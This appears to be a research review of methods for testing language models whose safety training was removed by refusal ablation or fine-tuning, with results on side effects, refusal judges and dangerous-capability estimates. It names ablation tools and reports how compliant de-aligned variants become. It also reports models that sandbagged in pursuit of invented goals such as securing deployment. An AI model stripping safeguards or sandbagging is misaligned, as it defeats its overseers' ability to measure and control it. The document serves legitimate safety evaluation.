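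The control copy also has to start from the safety-trained original. In OpenAI's paper *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuning the helpful-only GPT-4o on harmless human-written data or on examples of cheating at coding tests raised its misalignment score to as much as three times the earlier level. The extra bad answers were mostly of the kinds that the model already gave. If the control started from the altered model, fine-tuning could amplify existing faults, and the tester would attribute them to fine-tuning.

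A harmless control also helps researchers who compare activations instead of answers. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that training on a narrow subject biases a model's activations so strongly that simple tools can reveal the subject. Someone comparing a chat model with its fine-tuned variant may therefore mistake traces of the fine-tuning examples for the mechanism of safety training. A copy trained on an equally narrow harmless subject shows how large such traces normally are.

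Starting from a base model does not avoid these problems. Khursheed and colleagues trained several open base models to follow instructions, using only harmless mathematics, and some of them then often refused harmful requests. They also found that training base models to comply often produced more misalignment than training finished chat models to comply. A helpful-only model that branches off before safety training can therefore still refuse requests and acquire faults that the original never had.

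### Character training as a remedy

Khursheed and colleagues argue that the faults come from shallow training, which teaches a model to comply without giving it a consistent character. They wrote a constitution, a document that describes how a helpful-only model should behave, and added questions about it to the training. In a second version, they also trained the models on synthetic documents based on the constitution.

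Both versions reduced emergent misalignment, regret and political censorship, and the models became better at refusing when the system prompt told them to. Without such an instruction, they still complied with nearly all harmful requests. To check whether the misalignment had merely become harder to trigger, the researchers gave the models harmful requests before asking them about seeking power. The models trained on documents gave misaligned answers slightly more often than they did without the harmful requests, but still far less often than other helpful-only models.

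Several faults remained. The models often validated delusions despite training against it, and they showed more misalignment when they answered without reasoning first. Some described themselves as trained to be harmless. The models were also colder. When a user mentioned a bereavement and then asked about something else, they often answered without expressing sympathy, and a system prompt asking for compassion only partly helped.

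The models trained on documents also sandbagged much more often than the originals or the other helpful-only models. Sometimes they did so when they had been given no goal, and in their reasoning they referred to one they had invented, such as securing deployment or avoiding the removal of knowledge.

This remedy makes a matched pair harder to interpret, because the constitution adds training that the original model never had. Anyone who wants to attribute a behaviour to safety training now has to separate the effect of removing the old training from the effect of adding the new. A developer that wants a dependable model for testing dangerous capabilities would probably still prefer one with a coherent character, provided that it does not sandbag.

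### How much removal tools differ

The size of ablation's side effects depends heavily on the tool and the model, though they might be expected to be smaller because ablation uses no example answers. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) tested four ablation tools on 16 chat models with roughly 7 to 15 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of school mathematics problems solved by the three models that had complete scores before and after treatment with three of the tools.

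| Original model | Before ablation | Heretic | DECCP | ErisForge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 44.6 | 40.1 | 43.6 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.5 | 48.4 | 47.6 | 48.3 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 70.9 | 52.1 | 72.4 | 70.5 |

The 95% margin of error on each score is about 2.5 points, so most of these differences could be chance, but Yi's drop of 18.8 points under Heretic is too large for that. The same variant lost less than two points on tests of general knowledge and common sense, so a tester who used only those would have concluded that its abilities were intact.

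Young suggests that the parts of the model used for mathematics may overlap with those used for refusal. The other two tools left Yi's mathematical ability intact, so Heretic's particular edit probably caused the loss. However, Young reports the number of remaining refusals only for Heretic, so the other tools may have preserved ability partly by removing fewer refusals. Young also made each variant only once, and a second run of Heretic might have given a better or worse result.

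Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 12B Unified* (August 2026) makes a larger comparison, of 12 altered versions of Google's Gemma 4 12B. One hobbyist took the measurements, nobody else has repeated them, and one language model judged all the answers. On 400 harmful requests, the original complied 21.0% of the time and the variants between 23.8% and 89.8%. The maker of the 23.8% variant designed it to comply only on security topics. The other 11 complied at least 45.8% of the time.

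The size of the edit was a poor guide to its effect. The most compliant variant differed from the original in only 1.8% of its weight matrices and other blocks of parameters. Another differed in 93% of them, complied 67.0% of the time and lost 22.4 points on a hard test of academic knowledge.

Averages also hid large differences between subjects. The variant with 45.8% average compliance answered 76% of the cybercrime requests but refused 82% of those about chemical and biological weapons. It would be reasonable to use for a study of hacking but very bad for a study of biosecurity, because the tester would mistake its refusals for a lack of knowledge.

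Testing several variants of the same original model helps separate the effects of removing refusals from the side effects of one particular edit. All 12 Gemma variants scored lower than the original on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, with drops of 1.6 to 17.2 points. On a sarcasm detection test, the changes ranged from a gain of 0.6 points to a loss of 24.7. The TruthfulQA loss probably comes with removing refusals from this model, while the sarcasm detection loss depends on who removed them. Abliterlitics found that the weight changes in the ten ablated variants were almost unrelated, which makes the variants' agreement on TruthfulQA more informative. The variants are not fully independent, though, because several makers used Heretic or tools derived from it.

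### Random and harmless directions

Ablation can change how a model behaves on tasks that involve no refusals. In the preprint *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, the independent researcher Fafuła (2026) asked four models to predict whether each of 60 Polish shares would rise or fall. The models were a Gemma 4 model, a Qwen3 model and ablated versions of both, and all four received the same briefings for 18 separate weeks. No model refused in any of the 21,600 predictions, but the ablated Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the ablated Qwen 7.4 points more often. None of the models could forecast the market, so the difference reflects a changed inclination to predict rises rather than a change in skill.

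Stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.008 in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen. So a tester cannot measure a side effect in one model and subtract it from another model's results.

Fafuła's experiment compared only original models with their ablated versions, so it cannot show whether the change in optimism is specific to the refusal direction or would follow from any edit of the same kind. Random-direction ablation, a control that Isaac and Gervais also used, addresses that question. The tester picks a random direction u of length 1, removes it with the same formula and runs the same tests. If the results match those for the refusal direction, the tester has no grounds for attributing the change to the refusal direction.

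A random direction can be too weak a comparison, however. For an activation vector h with d numbers, the average share of its squared length that lies along a random direction is

(h·u)² / ‖h‖² = 1/d

With 4,000 numbers, that is 0.025%. The refusal direction comes from a large difference between two groups of prompts, so removing it will usually change the activations much more. If the model still works after the random edit, that may be only because the edit was tiny. A fairer control strengthens the random edit until it changes the activations as much as the real one does.

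Harmless-direction ablation removes a direction that carries meaning but has nothing to do with refusal. A tester can compute one by the usual subtraction, using two groups of ordinary prompts, such as questions about cooking and questions about travel. If removing this direction lowers mathematical performance as much as removing the refusal direction does, the damage comes from removing meaningful information in general. If only removing the refusal direction lowers it, refusal and mathematics may share internal mechanisms.

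A related technique, which Young calls projected ablation, changes the edit itself. It removes whatever the refusal direction has in common with ordinary prompts before ablating. If b is the average vector for harmless prompts, scaled to length 1, the corrected direction is

r′ = r − (r·b) b

which the tester then scales back to length 1. Take the earlier example with two numbers, in which refused prompts average (3, 4), ordinary prompts average (1, 4) and r is (1, 0). Plain ablation moved the ordinary average to (0, 4). The corrected direction is proportional to (4, −1), which is perpendicular to (1, 4), so ablating it leaves the ordinary average exactly where it was. The refused average becomes about (1.12, 4.47), which points the same way as (1, 4). The method protects only the average, and individual harmless prompts can still move.

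### Capability tests and output divergence

Ordinary capability tests catch the most damaging mistake in this research, which is to conclude that the original model never had an ability that the edit destroyed. One test is not enough. *What does abliteration actually cost*, an informal post about an ablated 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, found a loss of only 0.66 points on a broad knowledge test but 5.75 and 6.87 points on two versions of TruthfulQA. Testers should include tasks close to the skill being studied, such as harmless chemistry for a study of chemical weapons or ordinary programming for a study of hacking.

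Reasoning models need a further check because they can fail by never finishing. The most compliant Gemma variant solved 66.9% of the mathematics problems, compared with 82.0% for the original. It ran out of space while still reasoning on 24% of the problems. When Abliterlitics scored only the finished answers, the variant was right 88.0% of the time and the original 88.7%. On this evidence, the edit mainly damaged the model's ability to stop reasoning and answer. Scoring only finished answers overstates the variant's accuracy if the unfinished problems were harder, so a report should give both scores.

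Output divergence is a broader check. It measures how far the altered model's word probabilities have moved from the original's on harmless prompts, where a clean removal should change little. If the original gives word fragment i the probability P(i) and the altered model gives it Q(i), the divergence is

D = Σ P(i) log (P(i) / Q(i))

It is zero when the two models agree completely. Young regards values below 0.1 as excellent and values above 1 as a significant shift.

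A high divergence is a useful warning. In Young's study of eight models, Heretic produced divergences from 0.043 to 1.646 and left between 2 and 54 refusals per 100 harmful requests. The two models with divergences above 1.6 also had the most refusals left, so Heretic had changed them a great deal without achieving its purpose. This doesn't fit the trade-off Young describes between changing the model and suppressing refusals, in which the most heavily changed models would have refused least.

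A low value of D is less reassuring. Young and Abliterlitics both measured only the first word fragment of each answer on 100 harmless prompts, so they could miss a model that begins its answers normally and changes later. Small changes in probability can also reverse an answer. Suppose the original model gives a true answer a probability of 0.55 and a false one 0.45, and ablation swaps them. The false answer is now more likely, but D is only about 0.02.

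*What abliteration actually costs and why KL won't tell you* reports a case of this kind (KL, for Kullback–Leibler, is the usual name for D). An ablated Qwen model had a divergence of only 0.034 on ordinary prompts, but the share of its TruthfulQA answers that contained a false statement rose from 18.6% to 30.6%. A simple classifier could still separate true statements from false ones in the model's activations almost as well as before, which suggests the model had kept the knowledge. The rate of falsehoods rose from 42.2% to 47.7% in a Llama model and did not rise in a Gemma model. This evidence is weak because the results rest on one ablation per model, and the forum LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its rule against work written with language models. Whether or not the results hold up, a low average divergence on ordinary prompts cannot rule out a change on other prompts.

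### Checking the judge

Most studies use software to count refusals. The simplest method searches for phrases such as "I cannot" or words such as "illegal", and it fails badly on de-aligned models, which often add a warning and then answer anyway. Young compared this method with a trained classifier on 900 answers from six ablated models. The keyword search labelled 27.8% of the answers (roughly 250) as refusals, and the classifier labelled 4.3%. The classifier gave the same label to about one in nine of the answers that the search had labelled as refusals.

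The keyword search's error ranged from 7 points for Llama to 50 points for Qwen2.5, where it found refusals in half of the answers and the classifier found none. Young's count of 42 remaining refusals per 100 for the Qwen2.5 model altered with Heretic comes from the same keyword method, which casts doubt on it. Many of those 42 may have been answers with a warning attached.

When Young dropped general words such as "illegal" from the search, the totals almost matched, at 96.8% and 95.7%. But the shorter list found only 28% of the answers that the classifier labeled as refusals, so similar totals can hide disagreement about individual answers.

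An unreliable judge does less harm if it makes the same errors on both models. Suppose that it marks a share a of refusals as compliance and a share b of compliant answers as refusals. If both models have the same a and b, then

measured difference = true difference × (1 − a − b)

If the judge's error rates a and b are both 10%, a true gap of 50 points is measured as 40, which is too small but in the right direction. If the error rates differ between the two models, the judge's labels can show a gap where none exists. We can't safely assume the rates are equal, because de-alignment changes how a model words its answers.

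A language model that reads the whole answer usually handles warnings and paraphrases better than a keyword search. In the Gemma comparison, its results differed from the keyword search's by up to 13 points in either direction, and it ranked a different variant first. But Abliterlitics calls the language model's verdicts trustworthy without reporting a comparison with human labels, and Young also checked one automatic method only against another.

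Human checking means that people label a sample of answers without knowing which model wrote them or what the judge decided. The tester then reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the share of answers on which the human and the judge agree, and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. *What abliteration actually costs and why KL won't tell you* gives a kappa of 0.61 for its judge of false statements, which means agreement was 61% of the way from chance to perfect. That is enough to detect a large difference but not to trust the exact percentages. The sample should include answers from both models, with kappa reported for each, because a pooled figure could hide the fact that the judge works well only on the original.

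### Faults in the files

Some differences have nothing to do with the removal method. The ablated Gemma in Fafuła's study came with an outdated chat template, the code that arranges the system prompt and the user's message into the text the model reads. The template wrapped the system prompt in stray brackets and programming symbols. Fafuła discovered this by checking the text each model received, fragment by fragment, then discarded the run and repeated it with the original model's template. An earlier pilot had compared models whose weights had been compressed by different programs to save memory. When the same question was repeated five times, predictions changed in 45% of cases, compared with 5% to 9% in the clean runs. Fafuła attributes this to the compression and a more complicated prompt.

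Uploaders' files also caused problems in the Gemma comparison. Six of the variants had broken configuration files and would not load until the hobbyist repaired them. Two fine-tuned variants had a fault that was harder to notice. Their maker had merged very small changes into a file format that was not precise enough to store them accurately, and rounding erased most of the edit. Abliterlitics avoided this by applying the changes separately. A tester who ran the merged files would have seen a nearly unchanged model and might have concluded that its safety training was very hard to remove.

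### What a report must state about its variant

A reader can judge a matched pair only if the report identifies the variant and shows how the tester checked it. This does not require harmful examples or a recipe for removing refusals. A report should state:

- the exact version of the original and of the variant, who made the variant, by which of the known methods, and whether its maker trained it further afterwards;
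- the numerical precision, chat template, system prompt, length limit and reasoning mode for both models, and whether the tester confirmed that both received identical text;
- how many refusals remain in the subject under study, since an overall compliance rate can hide a subject on which the variant still refuses;
- both models' scores on ordinary tests, including one close to the skill in question, with unfinished answers counted separately;
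- the output divergence, with the number and kind of prompts and how much of each answer it covers;
- which control edits or control training runs the tester made, how large they were, and whether the main result also appears in a second variant of the same original;
- whether the variant sandbags when it has a reason to, and whether it can still refuse on instruction;
- how the tester identified refusals, how many answers people checked, and how well they agreed with the judge on each model;
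- any runs that the tester discarded and any departures from the original plan, both of which Fafuła lists in full.

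## Measuring the capability behind refusals

After checking a matched pair, a tester still has to decide what to measure, since compliance alone does not show capability. Ideally, Dombrowski and colleagues would ask both models realistic dangerous questions and compare the answers with an expert key. They know of no such test, and publishing one could help an attacker. Their Safety Gap Toolkit, released in July 2025, instead measures willingness and knowledge separately and multiplies the two.

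### Willingness times knowledge

The toolkit measures willingness with 1,111 open-ended questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. A language model wrote the questions, and a safety classifier removed any that it labeled safe. Another language model classifies each answer by whether the tested model complied. There is no answer key, so a confident but useless answer can still count as compliance.

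The toolkit measures knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions about science related to such weapons. The questions are mostly harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. If a model does refuse, the toolkit can still get an answer from the probabilities the model gives to each possible first word fragment of its reply. For example, if a model gives 90% to "I" (the start of a refusal), 5% to B, 2% each to A and C, and 1% to D, the toolkit ignores the refusal and records B. This works well for models that answer at once, but it may underrate a model that needs to reason before choosing.

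If C is the compliance rate and A the accuracy, the estimate of usable dangerous capability is

E = C × A

and the safety gap is the difference between the altered model's E and the original's. As an illustration, take a model with 85% accuracy whose compliance rises from 5% to 95% when a tester removes its safety training. Its E is 0.05 × 0.85 ≈ 0.04 before and 0.95 × 0.85 ≈ 0.81 after, so the gap is about 0.77. A smaller model with the same compliance rates but only 55% accuracy has a gap of about 0.50. In this example the larger model's gap is wider only because it knows more.

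### What the toolkit found

Dombrowski and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3 models, from 1 to 405 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion. They removed refusals by fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers and, separately, by refusal ablation. They could not produce a good ablated version of the largest Llama or the smallest Qwen. The table gives their biology results, and its last two columns show the formula applied to their rounded scores.

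| Model | Accuracy, original | Compliance, original | Compliance, fine-tuned | Compliance, ablated | Gap, fine-tuned | Gap, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 57% | 2% | 58% | 67% | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3B | 66% | 3% | 70% | 85% | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Llama 8B | 73% | 0% | 73% | 98% | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82% | 18% | 78% | 99% | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Llama 405B | 85% | 3% | 80% | – | 0.65 | – |
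| Qwen 0.5B | 51% | 74% | 51% | – | −0.15 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B | 67% | 75% | 79% | 92% | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Qwen 7B | 75% | 43% | 98% | 99% | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 32B | 81% | 20% | 95% | 100% | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 72B | 84% | 21% | 92% | 98% | 0.60 | 0.65 |

Dombrowski and colleagues say compliance rose from under 5% in most original models to as much as 95%. That fits most of the Llama models, but the original Qwen models already complied with between 20% and 75% of the biology requests. Where ablation worked, it raised compliance to at least 98% in every model with 7 billion or more parameters.

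Accuracy on the biology questions stayed within two points of the original model's after ablation or harmful fine-tuning, except in the smallest Qwen model, where it fell six points. This is good evidence that safety training had left the tested knowledge in place.

The toolkit also checks whether removal damages ordinary answers. It asks 100 trivia questions and has a language model grade the replies. Fine-tuning typically lowered quality by 10 to 30 points, although the 405-billion-parameter Llama lost only five. Ablated models mostly stayed within two points of their originals. But trivia is a narrow check and could miss other losses. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026), for example, an ablated Llama model lost 7.1 points on TruthfulQA. The formula for E also leaves out quality, so an ablated model and a badly damaged fine-tuned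 one can get the same E score.

Dombrowski and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on harmless answers, to imitate a customer who weakens the safety training by accident. A thousand of these examples raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama's compliance on biology from zero to 86%, more than the harmful examples did, even though many of the harmless answers were refusals. The same fine-tuning lowered the two largest Qwen models' accuracy on the cybersecurity questions by eight or nine points, so it was not a reliable way to measure their knowledge.

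### Why the gap grows with size

Compliance also contributed to the measured growth. The illustration held it fixed and therefore attributed all of the growth to accuracy. Between the smallest and largest Llama models, the gap after fine-tuning roughly doubled, from 0.32 to 0.65. Accuracy rose by a factor of 1.49, from 57% to 85%, and the increase in compliance caused by fine-tuning grew by a factor of 1.38, from 56 to 77 percentage points. Accuracy therefore explains only a little more than half of the growth.

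In the Qwen family, the gap in compliance between the original and ablated versions was wider for the larger model, mainly because its original version refused more often. The 1.5-billion-parameter original complied with 75% of requests, while the 72-billion-parameter original complied with only 21%. Ablation raised those rates to 92% and 98%.

A wide gap can thus mean that the altered model is very capable or merely that the original was very cautious. The 70-billion-parameter Llama has a smaller gap after ablation than the 8-billion-parameter model (0.66 against 0.73), yet its altered version has the higher E (0.81 against 0.73). The altered model's own score is more useful for assessing the misuse risk of open weights, because an attacker can use that version. The gap is more useful for judging how much the safety training held back.

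The illustration's reasoning does apply to the larger ablated models. Once compliance is close to 100%, it can hardly rise further, so any increase in E has to come from accuracy, and E is practically a multiple-choice score.

Testing the original models would have given little warning of this. E for the original Llama rose from about 0.01 at 1 billion parameters to about 0.03 at 405 billion, and a developer who tested only the released versions might have dismissed that increase.

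### Weaknesses of the formula

A model that knows nothing about biology gets about 25% of four-option questions right by guessing. If it also complies with everything, its E is 0.25, which looks like substantial dangerous capability. The usual correction for guessing is

A′ = (A − 0.25) / 0.75

which turns 85% into 80% and 55% into 40%. With the compliance rates from the illustration, the two gaps become 0.72 and 0.36, so the larger model's gap is now twice the smaller one's instead of about one and a half times. Leaving guessing in the score makes weak models look too dangerous and understates how quickly capability grows.

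Models can also answer some questions correctly from the answer options alone. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) gave three models only the options from the WMDP biology questions, and all three picked the right one in 405 cases, or 31.8% of the set. Three models guessing independently at random would all be right on about 1.6% of questions. Such a success isn't always a flaw in the test, because a model may work out the question from the options. *BenchMarker* (2026) therefore also asks models to guess the missing question, and counts a shortcut only if they choose the right option but guess the wrong question. *Deep Ignorance* drops all 405 questions. The remaining 868 are a stricter test of knowledge, but some of the dropped questions may have been fair.

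It is harder to tell whether the ability to answer harmless questions carries over to dangerous ones. Someone can recognise the right fact among four options without being able to plan a procedure, notice when it fails and fix it. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their formula will overestimate capability if models are worse at the dangerous questions than at the harmless ones.

Better questions can narrow this difference. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), an assessment of a coding model from Meta, uses a test of practical laboratory troubleshooting in which several options may be correct. The median human expert scored 33%, so superficial familiarity is much less likely to produce a high score. Another test in the report covers organisms that resemble dangerous ones but can do less harm, which brings the questions closer to the real subject without publishing hazardous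 details. Both tests still measure the ability to answer questions, not the ability to complete a project.

Multiplying average compliance by average accuracy is also valid only if a model is equally willing to answer on topics it knows well and topics it knows badly. Suppose it answers every request on one topic, where its accuracy is 55%, and refuses every request on another, where its accuracy would be 95%. Average compliance is 50% and average accuracy is 75%, so the formula gives 0.375. The true figure is 0.55 / 2 = 0.275, because the model answers only on the first topic. Calculating E separately for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, as Dombrowski and colleagues do, reduces this error but does not remove the error from differences within each field.

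A tester who used the same questions to measure accuracy and willingness to answer could at least see whether the model was willing to answer the particular items it got right. FAR.AI's summary of *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) describes a design of this kind, in which the team took the WMDP questions that a classifier labelled dangerous and rephrased them as open-ended requests. The paper itself describes newly generated questions instead.

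Finally, C depends on how well the tester removed the refusals. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, the team's ablated model gave harmful answers to 55.5% of a standard set of requests, while a publicly available ablated version of the same original model reached 82.5%. A team using only the weaker version would have underestimated the gap considerably. It makes sense to try several methods and report the strongest result from those that leave the model's other abilities intact.

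### Fewer refusals without more skill

A test in which the model has to do the work avoids some of these problems, because the tester can check the result. Isaac and Gervais took this approach in May 2026 with legitimate security tasks, such as classifying a weakness, explaining a correction to a program or repairing faulty code. Their suite has 60 prompts: 30 security tasks, 20 harmless general tasks and 10 requests outside the permitted scope. They report five main measures for each version of a model:

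- how often it refuses the security tasks;
- how often it makes a real attempt at them;
- its score on them, from 0 to 1;
- its score on the general tasks;
- its unsafe compliance, the share of out-of-scope requests that it answers with something resembling a procedure.

The table lists attempts and scores separately because a model can stop refusing and still produce nonsense. The figures are averages for three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters.

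| Version | Refusals | Security score | General score | Unsafe compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Random direction removed | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| One refusal direction removed | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Four refusal directions removed | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned on harmless general tasks | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| Fine-tuned on security tasks | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.13 |

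Removing one refusal direction raised unsafe compliance far more than the security score, which gained only 0.04. There was little room for a larger gain because refusals on the security tasks fell by only six percentage points. Even perfect answers to the tasks the models stopped refusing would have added just 0.06. The original models already attempted most of the tasks but did them badly, and removing refusals does not correct wrong answers.

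Even the gain of 0.04 is doubtful. In an earlier trial on 26 of the prompts, the same kind of ablation lowered the security scores of all three Qwen models by 8 to 12 points, but on the full suite it raised the scores of the two larger ones. An effect that changes direction with the choice of prompts is too unstable to count as recovered skill. The rise in unsafe compliance is much larger, but with 10 prompts and three models it amounts to about 11 more answers out of 30. Isaac and Gervais also count any procedural-sounding answer as compliance, whether or not it would work. They sensibly say that if refusals fall and success does not rise, the tester may claim only that refusals fell.

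Ablation can reveal much more when refusals are the main obstacle. In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) asked three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder to rewrite 70 safe Python programs so that they contained a common database weakness. The purpose was defensive, since researchers need flawed code to train and test detection software. They ran each original model and its ablated version three times on every program, and counted a success when a scanner flagged the result and human reviewers confirmed the weakness.

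| Model | Programs | Refusals, original | Success, original | Success, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Longer web applications | 0% | 32% | 25% |
| 3B | Short samples | 7% | 50% | 48% |
| 7B | Longer web applications | 73% | 22% | 90% |
| 7B | Short samples | 5% | 94% | 89% |
| 14B | Longer web applications | 100% | 0% | 88% |
| 14B | Short samples | 100% | 0% | 97% |

The 14-billion-parameter model scored zero before ablation because it refused everything, but after ablation it did the task nearly every time. The smallest model hardly ever refused, yet it failed on at least half of the programs both before and after ablation. In some failed answers it copied the safe program and added a comment, and in others it changed the wrong part of the code.

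On the longer programs, the original 7-billion-parameter model answered only about 27% of the requests but succeeded on 81% of those it answered. A tester could have used the 81% to predict how often the model would succeed if it stopped refusing, and the ablated version's 90% was reasonably close. This prediction is safe only if the refused tasks are about as hard as the others, and it can't be made for a model that refuses everything.

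Carleo and colleagues conclude that ablation can release only abilities the models already have. Their results support this, but only for one family of models and one kind of weakness. They had no tests to show that the rewritten programs still worked. The output divergences between their original and ablated models were 1.39 to 1.57, a significant shift on Young's scale, so their claim that the edit left the models' abilities unharmed is weaker than the success rates suggest.

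### Why a gain from task training is not proof of hidden skill

Isaac and Gervais got their best security score by fine-tuning a model on 240 security examples. The model's refusals before fine-tuning can account for less than half of the gain, so most of it came from something else that fine-tuning changed.

Fine-tuning on 480 harmless general examples raised the security score only to 0.50, so the content of the security examples mattered. From those, the models may have learned how to analyse code, or which terms and layout a good answer contains. Isaac and Gervais scored the main suite with automatic rules, which could reward the second kind of learning as much as the first.

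They also ran a small test in which a repair had to pass the program's own tests, which is harder to do just by using the right vocabulary. The original model and the version with one refusal direction removed each passed one of four tasks, and the version trained on security tasks passed two. Four tasks are far too few to measure anything precisely, but a gain of one repair is much less impressive than a jump from 0.46 to 0.87.

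A better design would leave one kind of task, such as code repair, out of the training examples and then test the model on that task. A memorised answer format would be less able to explain any improvement, though the model could still have learned something new. Whether the ability was new or already present matters a great deal for estimating what safety training had suppressed, but less for estimating what an attacker could do with open weights, since the attacker can run the same training.

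### Vulnerability analysis with matched pairs

A larger study of legitimate security work appeared in July 2026. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Refusal*, compared Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 27B with publicly released ablated versions of each. They define the usefulness of an answer as

U = C × Q

where C now records whether the answer is usable and Q is its quality if it is. An answer can fail on C because the model refused or because its output was malformed. Unlike the toolkit's formula, this one takes both terms from the same answer, so it does not have to assume that knowledge carries over from a different set of questions.

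The models were given tasks ranging from simple to demanding: deciding whether code was vulnerable, naming the type of weakness, pointing to the vulnerable lines, finding the root cause and writing a fix. Most tasks came in three wordings: an ordinary code review, a review that the prompt described as authorised, and a review phrased in security terms. The table gives the averages over the three wordings, with unusable answers counted as failures.

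| Task | Gemma, original | Gemma, ablated | Qwen, original | Qwen, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the code vulnerable? (% correct) | 58.4 | 57.2 | 55.7 | 56.8 |
| Type of weakness (% correct) | 19.3 | 18.5 | 13.5 | 15.8 |
| First line named is vulnerable (%) | 9.0 | 10.1 | 4.1 | 7.0 |

None of these models did the work well. Random guessing would get half of the first task right. The ablated versions were somewhat better at locating vulnerable lines in both families, while results on the easier tasks varied by family. Only the Gemma pair attempted to find the root cause. The original Gemma model put a correct line first slightly more often (29.4% against 28.3%), but the ablated model's full list overlapped slightly more with the correct lines.

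The difference was much larger on the repair task. Li and colleagues asked both Gemma models to repair 59 real vulnerabilities in Java programs, using all three wordings for each, which made 177 attempts per model.

| Stage reached | Original | Ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Usable repair | 53 (29.9%) | 120 (67.8%) |
| Repair applies to the program | 44 (24.9%) | 115 (65.0%) |
| Program compiles | 16 (9.0%) | 58 (32.8%) |
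| Known attack no longer works | 3 (1.7%) | 12 (6.8%) |
| Passes the full set of tests | 2 (1.1%) | 6 (3.4%) |

The ablated model produced six complete repairs, compared with the original's two. Most of the increase came from answering more often, as it gave 2.26 times as many usable answers. Of its usable answers, 5.0% passed every test, compared with 3.8% for the original. With so few successes, this difference in quality could easily be chance.

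Wording explains much of the gap in usable answers. The original Gemma gave 32 usable repairs out of 59 under the ordinary wording, 13 when the prompt added that the review was authorised, and 8 when it used security terms. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found a similar pattern in 2,390 conversations from an approved cyber-defence competition, where models refused 12.2% of requests overall but 30.5% of those containing words such as "exploit". However, Li and colleagues do not say how many of Gemma's unusable repairs were refusals, and some may have been in the wrong format.

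The ablated model's advantage disappeared with the ordinary wording. The original completed two Java repairs and the ablated model completed one. Li and colleagues then tested Python and C or C++ programs using only the ordinary wording. The original again completed more repairs, six to five in Python and seven to four in C or C++, and gave more usable answers in both. Ablation would have seemed slightly harmful to a tester who used only the ordinary wording and essential to one who used only security language.

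The differences in locating vulnerable lines are harder to interpret. Both versions of each model gave usable answers at least 97% of the time in the main comparison, so there were too few refusals for their removal to explain much of an improvement. Safety training may have made the original models' answers vaguer or more cautious without making them refuse. There is some evidence for this in the criminal-law study, where manual inspection found that the original model sometimes left crucial details of an offence out of its summaries, while the ablated model kept them.

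Ablation may also have changed the models in ways unrelated to safety, as in the share-price predictions that Fafuła studied. Li and colleagues used only one ablated version of each original model and no random-direction control, so they cannot distinguish between these explanations. Small differences are also hard to interpret because the models' answers were unstable. When Li and colleagues changed only the amount of security vocabulary in a prompt, the original Gemma changed its answer about the type of weakness in 28% to 33% of cases, and the ablated version did so in about 29%.

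## Finding which behaviours come from safety training

Refusals are the most obvious product of safety training, but it may also produce warnings, vague answers or a readiness to report wrongdoing. A matched pair can help testers find out which of these it produces. Suppose a chat model adds warnings to its answers about medicines, and the warnings stop after a tester edits the model to remove its safety training. Safety training may have caused the warnings, but the edit may instead have damaged another ability the model needed to write them, or the model may have learned from new training examples to leave them out. If the warnings continue, they may come from pretraining or instruction tuning, or the edit may have missed the part of the safety training that produces them.

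A simple formula keeps these possibilities apart. If the original model shows a behaviour at rate b and the altered model at rate b′, then

b′ − b = −ks + e + t

Here s is the amount that safety training adds to the rate, k is the share of that amount that the edit removes, e is the edit's side effects, and t is what any new training taught (zero for plain ablation). The tester wants to know s but can measure only b′ − b. Suppose safety training adds 20 points, plain ablation removes half of that, and side effects add 10 points. The measured change is then zero, even though safety training has a large effect. Real effects may not simply add together, but the example shows why an unchanged rate is weak evidence that safety training has no effect.

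Controls such as removing a random direction or fine-tuning on harmless data help to estimate e and t, but k is harder to check. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, 2026) applied one ablation procedure to 24 open-weight models, and Mistral Large's refusal rate did not change. Other tools do remove that model's refusals, so the result reflects a limit of the edit, not where the refusals came from. If a warning survives an edit, a tester should at least confirm that the edit removed refusals on the same subject before concluding that the warning did not come from safety training.

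### What a list of prompts leaves out

The method is also partly circular. Testers usually make a de-aligned variant from a list of prompts that the original model refuses, so the edit mainly removes whatever those prompts have in common. If they test the variant on similar prompts, safety training will seem to explain nearly everything on the list and very little outside it. Such an edit can leave a lot of behaviour unchanged. The ablated Qwen model, for example, stopped refusing political questions but kept to the Chinese Communist Party's line.

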